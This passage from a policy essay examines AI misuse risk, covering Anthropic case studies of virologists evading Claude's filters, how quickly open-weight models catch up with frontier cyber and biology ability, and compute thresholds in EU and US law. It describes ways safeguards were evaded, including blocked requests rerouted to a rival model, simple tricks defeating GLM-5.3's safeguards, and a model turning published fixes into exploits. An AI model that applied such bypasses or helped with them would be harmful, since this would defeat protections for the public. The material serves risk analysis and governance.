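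In biology, Anthropic describes five research projects but no attacks. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It published the cases because the same research could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, and because the scientists had bypassed its controls to use Claude.

In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute so that it would spread more easily or evade the immune system. They were using a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers sent blocked requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

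In another case, a researcher used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of request, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have.

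The newer Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins, researchers worked with Claude largely unhindered.

Claude's help ranged from tidying documents to real research assistance. But these are case studies, which don't compare similar people working with and without the model, and the estimates of how much Claude helped are Anthropic's own. Anthropic doesn't regard the cases as evidence that Claude has made a biological threat imminent.

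### The case for acting before the harm

The frontier-first argument could hold even if all of these cases turned out to be trivial, because it concerns future harm. It relies on three premises: some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable models, those abilities could enable far more harm than anyone has yet recorded, and safeguards have to be in place before that harm occurs.

Anthropic's tests give some support to the idea that dangerous abilities emerge as models become more capable. In 2025, they clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its 2026 models, Anthropic writes that the evidence is "no longer certain" and that it can't offer the same assurance, but it hasn't shown that these models provide such help.

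The change is easier to see in cybersecurity. The undergraduates' zero-days and the largely automated data thefts depended on models that could work for hours with little supervision. But open-weight models soon gain similar abilities. Epoch AI puts the best of them only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability.

The premise about scale is the hardest to test. It is most plausible for biology, because a pathogen spreads on its own once released. Bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, according to Anthropic, and it hasn't caused a pandemic mainly because it doesn't yet spread efficiently from person to person. If someone succeeded even once in making it do so, the damage could exceed that of every case in the companies' reports combined.

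However, an attacker would also need materials, a laboratory and practical skill, none of which a chatbot can supply. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already seem to have had most of these, so Claude could mainly save them time. A novice would learn more from the model but would still have no laboratory. The feared catastrophe therefore requires either a capable group that wants to cause it or a model good enough to make up for a lot of missing skill.

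Anthropic's analysis suggests that AI will lead to more cyberattacks, but not necessarily worse ones. AI has reduced the cost of an attack and left the potential payoff largely unchanged, so criminals can now profit from attacking victims who weren't worth the trouble before. The total harm could still be very large.

The argument for putting safeguards first is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can undo an epidemic or make people forget how to start one. But most of the burden of precaution falls on legitimate researchers. Anthropic restricts a wide range of biological questions on Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution", and many of the people who ask them are trying to cure diseases. The restrictions may well be justified, but the irreversibility of some harms can't alone establish how much precaution is enough.

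### How a rare catastrophe compares with a certain harm

An invented example shows how much depends on the probabilities. Suppose that one kind of misuse causes 10,000 units of harm every year without fail. Another kind has a 0.1% chance each year of causing 10 million units, and otherwise causes none. The expected harm from the second kind is

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 units a year,

which is exactly the same as for the first.

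After ten years, the first kind has caused 100,000 units of harm, and there is a 99% chance that the second has caused none. Records of past harm can't settle the ranking on their own, because the second kind would very likely look harmless.

The same arithmetic is also a reason to be cautious about claims that the catastrophe matters more. If its yearly chance is 1%, its expected harm is ten times that of the certain misuse, and if the chance is 0.01%, its expected harm is a tenth. Nobody can come close to measuring the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic to within a factor of ten. People who disagree about whether frontier models or fine-tunes are more dangerous may just be assuming different values for that chance.

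The comparison should also exclude harm that would have happened without AI. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe was already 0.08% before the model existed, the model adds only 0.02 percentage points, or 2,000 expected units a year. If people would have caused 4,000 of the 10,000 certain units with older tools, AI accounts for only 6,000.

### What general models add to existing risks

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) developed a six-step framework for assessing this added harm, or marginal risk. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how large the risk already is without open models and what defences already exist, before looking for evidence that open models make things worse. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties.

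Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two types of misuse. For software that automatically finds security flaws, they judged the added risk from open models to be low. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence yet that anyone had successfully used an open model this way for malicious purposes.

They judged the added risk of sexual images of real people to be considerable. Unlike Photoshop, a fine-tuned model let people without any skill make such images, and there were already victims. The models could run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop them from spreading.

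They didn't analyze biology in the same way, but they cited two 2024 studies that found language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

Kapoor and colleagues compared open models with closed ones and with older tools, and found clearer evidence of added risk for sexual images than for cyberattacks or biology. This doesn't show that fine-tunes are more dangerous than frontier models, since a poorly understood risk can still be large.

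Much of their evidence is now out of date. They based their low estimate for cyberattacks on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The cases from 2026 give reason to doubt both. Criminals appear to have used AI to find at least one new flaw, and Anthropic believes that attackers can now, at least in theory, rebuild their malware faster than defenders can learn to detect it. Defenders have also benefited, since Google uses its own AI agents to find and repair flaws.

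The added cyber risk from general models is therefore probably higher than it was in early 2024. But the best-documented attacks used hosted models, so they don't show that the added risk from open models has risen as much. If the overall harm to the public had grown enormously, Epoch AI's polls might have shown some sign of it.

In biology, the 2024 studies tested models much weaker than today's, so their reassuring results no longer apply to the frontier, and no equally clear results have replaced them. Anthropic's cases show that trained virologists want to use frontier models badly enough to evade the company's controls, which suggests that they find the models useful. The cases don't show how much more likely an epidemic has become.

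Newer evidence confirms that the added risk from sexual images is considerable, but it complicates the comparison between open and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that a closed release is automatically safer, and Grok's output in the winter of 2025–26 justified that warning.

### Limits on access to the strongest models

Laboratories have responded to this uncertainty by limiting who can use their most capable models. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that in June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept a version called Mythos 5 under tighter control. Both versions use the same core model, with different safeguards depending on the user. Anthropic says other developers have taken similar steps with their frontier biology capabilities.

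Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026. The safeguards may well be the reason, and the fact that the bird flu researcher fell back on weaker models suggests they have some effect. But Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by then, and attackers already getting what they wanted from Opus had little reason to switch.

Filters also have trouble with research that could be used for good or harm, as the venom and toxin cases show. Anthropic designed its biology filter to stop novices from making known weapons, so the filter let through expert work on new compounds. The company concludes that a filter can't reliably identify what an expert intends, and that frontier biology capabilities are safe to offer only to verified users.

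One company's safeguards can't contain the risk alone. If Claude refuses a request, the user can send it to a rival's model, as the chikungunya researchers' platform did automatically. Anthropic doesn't report how much the rival's model helped. If it helped a lot, Claude's safeguards added little protection in that case.

### Could small biological models be more dangerous?

Specialized biology models are the most awkward objection to the claim that misuse risk comes mainly from frontier general models. They learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. They can't hold a conversation or write software, and developers can train them with far less compute than a frontier language model needs. If they could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen or toxin, the largest models would not be the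 only concern, and perhaps not even the main one.

The US government took this possibility seriously in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2022, researchers at a small American drug-discovery company reported that one of their narrow models had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours. They did not make any of the molecules. Turning such a list into a weapon would take much more work, but they had produced it without a frontier model.

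A specialised model still needs a user who knows what to ask, how to judge the answer and how to test it in a laboratory. A general model can help with all of that. One researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and then a system for generating improved ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis. Because the general model was used to build the specialised tool, it would make little sense to attribute the risk to only one of them.

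Biologists appear to use both general language models and specialised tools. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These figures reflect ordinary science, not misuse, but people with harmful aims would probably combine the tools in similar ways.

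The objection therefore weakens the link between a model's size and its danger, but it doesn't show that frontier models are safe. It also doesn't support the claim about fine-tunes, which concerns sexual imagery and the hobbyists who make it, because specialised biological models mostly come from research groups and companies.

The original case for regulating frontier models has a gap. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models to existing law because they assumed that anyone who builds a dangerous one intends the harm or should foresee it. But a research group that trains a model to design vaccines intends no harm, and may not foresee what a stranger could do with the model after downloading it.

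## How quickly do frontier abilities reach models that anyone can fine-tune?

An ability that only closed frontier models have today may be in a downloadable model within months. After that, anyone can fine-tune the model, and nobody can withdraw it. Researchers measure this delay as the time since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open-weight model.

### The lag in cyber and general ability

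In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Epoch combines the results of many cybersecurity tests into a single score for each model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

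However, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only four or five months after closed models of similar ability. The rest of the lag built up after the release, because the lag keeps growing until a better open model appears. The lag at release is more useful for predicting when a dangerous ability will become downloadable.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test to measure open-weight models' lag at release. On 70 short tasks, ranging from easy enough for a novice to hard for an expert, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did as well as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives this second comparison less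 weight because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, unlike well-defended real ones.

Others have made similar estimates. The Decoder reports one from Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a person would take to do the hacking tasks they can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's findings on several abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares release dates for general ability, using an index of broad test scores.

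| Ability | Who estimated it, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI, 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cyber | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber | Lyptus Research, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Visual reasoning (furniture assembly) | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

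A lag of a few months can make a large difference when frontier abilities are improving fast. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a lag of 5.7 months means open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed ones can.

The true lag could be longer or shorter than the estimates. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag longer. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a given score has often benefited from a little luck. Because testers usually run more closed models than open ones, this luck may exaggerate the closed models' lead.

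Models with similar lags can also differ greatly in usefulness. By Raschka's measure, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, was 95 days behind. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Test scores can also overstate the abilities of open models. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

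There is very little evidence on how quickly biology abilities reach models that anyone can fine-tune. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

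### Images and video

The lag for images is harder to express in months because the main rankings come from votes. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, people see two pictures made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. In June 2026, the best closed model had a rating of 1339 and the best open-weight model 1230. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would choose the closed model's picture about 65% of the time. The lag was at least four months, because the open model rated below OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, which was already at the top of another ranking in February, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*.

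Open models have improved since then. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that makes a high-quality image in under 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Alibaba based its claim to have beaten Google on its own tests. Closed models dominated video generation until late 2025, but by November 2026 at least one open-weight model ranked in the top three in blind votes (gen-ai.news, *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, 2026).

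A small lag in quality may hardly matter for deepfakes, which need only be good enough to deceive or humiliate. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified 71% of AI images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, when guessing would get about 50%. The summary doesn't separate open models from closed ones, but an open model several months behind the best is still recent.

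### How abilities reach small models

The simplest way for frontier abilities to reach the public is for a company to publish the weights of a strong model, but the model may be too large for a hobbyist's computer. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would take up 550 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of twenty gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. A criminal group could rent enough hardware to run or fine-tune it, but a person with one graphics card needs a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone with money can therefore adapt a frontier ability after a few months, and someone at home can do so after up to a year.

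Distillation is one of several ways developers can fit more ability into a small model. They collect a strong model's answers to many questions and train a weaker model to imitate them. They need access to the strong model but not its weights, so a company can keep its weights secret and still lose some of its lead.

Compression makes an existing model smaller. The most common form, quantisation, stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter and 15 gigabytes at four bits, small enough to fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat.

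Training smaller models on more data also helps. A rule from 2022 gives the mix of model size and training data that reaches a given level of performance with the least training compute. Epoch AI found that developers of recent open-weight models had used about 20 times more data per parameter than the rule recommends. This makes training less efficient, but it produces a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

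Users can get more from a model without changing it by letting it work for longer. In the Lyptus Research tests, one OpenAI model could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens (pieces of text), and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore partly make up for the model's weakness by spending more time and money.

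These abilities are also getting cheaper to use. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that appeared five months later and did about as well on the short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. Prices for closed models are falling too. Puri calculates that GPT-4.1 costs about a fifteenth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in early 2023, though the two perform similarly on many tests.

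### What could someone do with a small model?

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, measured how quickly language models of a given ability were shrinking. He took the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests, including mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, he took all the models above a given average score and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest. Among models scoring above 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

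The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so a score of 35% was well below the best open models. Puri last checked several of his online sources in May 2025, which suggests the tenfold fall happened before most of today's models existed. He also acknowledges developers may tune their models to do well on these tests without making them more useful.

Puri then estimated the hardware that one person would need for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud, deepfakes and similar campaigns. He based each campaign on a real case to keep its scale realistic. One was a network of automated accounts that posted roughly 50,000 to 100,000 messages about Brexit, and another was an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He divided each campaign into the text, images and audio that an AI would have to produce, and measured the computation for each piece on an Nvidia V100, an older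 data-centre chip. Some quantities were uncertain, such as the size of the model or the length of a fake voicemail, so he repeated the calculation many times with different values.

For every campaign, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could cover a large part of the range of estimates. The United States did not restrict exports of either chip. Ten V100s would cover even the high estimates for all the campaigns, and Puri found that a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

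These calculations show that modest hardware could produce the material, but not that the campaigns would work. Puri ran no real campaigns, and he assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters were good enough. He cites some evidence for this assumption. In one experiment, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised faces made by a model with under a billion parameters as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. His evidence on phishing is weaker. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Several small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a popularity ranking of chatbots, but that doesn't establish that they are equally good at phishing.

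Being able to generate 100,000 posts on a laptop also doesn't solve the main problem of most influence operations, which is finding readers. Puri's results are more worrying for voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion, where one convincing message to one person can be enough.

### Advance warning or a few months' delay?

Because of the lag, tests of frontier models give advance warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous in April, governments and companies should prepare for a downloadable model that can do it by the autumn. AISI describes the gap as "preparation time" for defenders.

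The warning was accurate in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it too could build complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from making open models look dangerous, but Epoch AI also scored GLM-5.3 not far behind Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165.

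Such forecasts can fail. In July, AISI cautioned that its past measurements couldn't predict whether open models would match the spring's sudden jump in cyber ability. The lag would also grow quickly if the few companies that publish strong models stopped doing so. Someone who fine-tunes a model for one narrow task might catch up with the frontier on that task sooner than a general index suggests.

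The opposite conclusion is that controls on frontier models delay access to their abilities by only months. Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos Preview away from criminals, but within about four months criminals could download a similar model with weak safeguards. On this view, governments should spend less effort on restricting frontier models and more on preparing for everyone to have these abilities.

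Both conclusions can be true, since a warning is useful only if it comes some months ahead. The practical disagreement is about whether defenders can do enough in those months, and the answer depends on the kind of misuse.

In cybersecurity, defenders can do a good deal before a comparable open model appears, because the model that finds a flaw can help to fix it. But users also have to install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model used them to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it. The most useful evidence would be the share of serious flaws that users have patched by the time a comparable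 open model appears. That share is probably high for browsers, which update themselves, and low for old hospital equipment.

A delay of a few months helps less in biology. Puri observes that designing a biological weapon with AI may be much easier than developing and distributing a vaccine. Governments could use the time to tighten control of laboratories and raw materials, but one open-weight model with the dangerous ability would permanently undo the protection from restrictions on closed models. Better evidence on how much models help people who lack expertise would help settle the matter, as would tests of whether developers can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of open models before release.

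Small models can already write fluent, persuasive text for fraud and propaganda, so controls on frontier models probably do little to delay these uses. If experiments showed that stronger models were much better at, say, keeping up a deception for weeks, that would suggest the controls cause a longer delay.

People can already make convincing sexual images at home without a frontier language model, so restricting frontier models now would not delay that. Advance warning could still be useful for video, where the leading models now produce sound and clips of 15 to 30 seconds. Testing closed video models could show police and hosting sites what home users will soon be able to make. The value of a delay depends on how quickly abusers adopt each better open model. Uploads to Civitai surged when Flux came out, which suggests that they adopt new models quickly.

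## Which models do compute thresholds catch, and could they be lowered?

Tests of closed models give advance warning only if developers actually run them. Several laws use training compute to decide which developers must.

### The rules in December 2026

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still gives 10²⁵ as the threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria it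 must consider include the kinds of input and output a model handles and how many people use it.

A second, lower compute threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the Commission looks for more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties, mainly about transparency and copyright, and free open-source models are exempt from some of them. When the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and another 126 that might exceed it.

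People who modify someone else's model rarely acquire these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says they use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

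California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance*.

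The American laws also cover fewer kinds of harm than the EU's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control. Most of the American bills add loss of control over AI. The EU adds harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. So a lower threshold in California would not by itself make anyone test whether an image model can produce sexual abuse imagery.

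### How far below the thresholds is a LoRA?

Suppose a gaming card performs 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second during training. In 15 minutes, the advertised time for making a LoRA of a real person, it would perform

900 × 3 × 10¹³ = 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The EU's systemic-risk threshold is about 370 million times higher, and would still be 37 million times higher if the card were ten times faster.

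The base models are much closer to the thresholds. Stable Diffusion's developers reported about 150,000 hours of training on A100 chips for the first version. At the chip's full rated speed, that would be 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but chips rarely reach that speed in training. At a third of it, the total would be a little over 5 × 10²² FLOP. The model that forum users still recommend to beginners may therefore fall below even the EU's lower figure. Its training compute would be in the same region as that of the eight example models in the Commission's guidelines, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

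Video models are harder to place, but a large open one probably takes between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a range estimated from model size rather than measured. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Alibaba's larger Wan models have about 14 billion parameters, so a model of that size would pass 10²³ FLOP after 1.2 trillion tokens and 10²⁵ after 120 trillion. A few seconds of video can contain tens of thousands of tokens. At 30,000 tokens a clip, those totals are equivalent to 40 million and 4 billion clips.

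Some people have proposed much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and the strictest would regulate training runs of 10²² FLOP or more.

| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the 15-minute LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on a gaming card | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Lowest threshold in the treaty proposals | 10²² | 370,000 |
| Stable Diffusion, first version (estimate) | About 5 × 10²² | 2 million |
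| EU indicator for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 3.7 million |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 370 million |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 3.7 billion |

The EU's rule for modified models doesn't catch the LoRA either. Its threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, which for Stable Diffusion is about 600,000 times what the LoRA needs. If the EU had counted the base model's compute towards every adaptation, anyone who fine-tuned a model above 10²³ FLOP would have become a provider under the AI Act, including hobbyists whose work has nothing to do with real people.

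### Were thresholds ever meant for image abuse?

Supporters of thresholds can reply that this comparison is unfair. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says that thresholds are poorly suited to non-consensual sexual imagery and that this problem needs other approaches. Thresholds are for "anticipated" risks from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon develop, such as substantially helping an amateur build a biological weapon.

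This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish thresholds because of deepfakes, since a rule about bioweapons can be worth having even if it does nothing about sexual abuse. But it also means that a government with only compute thresholds has no policy on image abuse, however strict the thresholds are.

The reply is less convincing for other kinds of misuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* listed disinformation among its examples of severe danger, and Puri points out that every model in his simulated disinformation and fraud campaigns was below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) says a threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition already fails for sexual imagery and probably for some fraud, but it could still hold for biological weapons.

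Thresholds can also miss part of a frontier company's product. If Aurora, Grok's separate image generator, took much less compute to train than the language model that processes requests, a rule that assesses each model separately could cover the language model but miss Aurora.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler give mainly practical reasons for basing thresholds on compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when no one can yet test the model or count its users. It is easy to calculate and hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will usually get a weaker model. Models that use more compute also cost more to train, so the rules fall mostly on companies that can afford to comply.

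In their scheme, crossing the threshold brings a model to the regulator's attention, and tests of what the model can do then determine which safeguards it needs. They don't claim that compute measures danger precisely, and they say most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all.

Without a filter like this, regulators would have to test every model or find another way to choose which ones to test. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, at a cost many startups couldn't afford. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

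Some of the practical advantages are still theoretical. Heim and Koessler say that outsiders such as cloud companies could verify a developer's figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on what developers report, with no independent technical check.

### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. She gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% as many parameters. Better data and training methods explain much of the difference. She also found that none of the policies justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

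Parameter count doesn't determine training compute, since a small model can train on a great deal of data. But other evidence supports Hooker's point about fixed thresholds. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that favours thresholds, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2023 by using about 5 × 10²⁴, half of the EU's threshold.

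Heim and Koessler acknowledge this trend and recommend updating the thresholds. They object that Hooker pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. Thresholds can still identify the few most advanced models when older abilities need less compute, as long as the most advanced models still use the most compute. But a fixed threshold meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability will eventually fail.

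Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that changes each year with the models released, and combine several measures into an index of risk. Such an index could in principle include an image model's potential for abuse, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh sexual abuse against cyberattacks.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a clear lack of consensus among researchers on compute thresholds. Some favour them, some oppose them, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk.

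### What the count leaves out

Developers can make a model more capable in ways that add little to its official training compute total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models and other techniques that can reduce training compute while preserving or improving a model's abilities.

Epoch AI, in an article with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives figures for some of these techniques. OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, which likely took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's original training. On a test of graduate-level science, o1 scored 77%, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it also spent longer on each question. In an early case of distillation, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training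 compute. A law that counts only the student's training compute leaves out the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

Laws differ in which compute they count toward a threshold. The EU AI Act's recitals include compute used before release to fine-tune a model and to generate synthetic training data. Biden's executive order, since revoked, left out synthetic data generation. Generating that data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusual model. Counting that much extra compute could push a model just below a threshold over it, but not a model at a tenth of the threshold.

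Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of a model's compute count, even though they accept that improvements after the main training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. One of their reasons is that many people repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so constant recounting would be impractical. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, prefer to count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters unless there is a clear reason to exclude it.

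California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold would have caught a rich company rebuilding a rival's open model. About a billion 15-minute LoRA fine-tunes together would have used that much compute.

None of these laws regulates inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers or images. *Beyond Training* therefore describes training thresholds as necessary but not sufficient.

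### Do frontier models still exceed 10²⁶?

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would apparently miss many models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic clarified that this figure includes post-training, such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

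California also counts post-training by the developer, so most of these models would seem to fall below its threshold. Anthropic could still be covered by the law, because some of California's duties apply to large companies that have trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of Anthropic's models may have exceeded that. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks the most capable ones, Fable and Mythos, probably did. But the duties that California attaches to each new frontier model don't apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is.

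Anthropic's total can't be compared exactly with the EU's because it isn't clear whether Anthropic included the compute for synthetic data or any larger model it used as a teacher, but some Claude models probably fall between the European and American thresholds. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ could cover more Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

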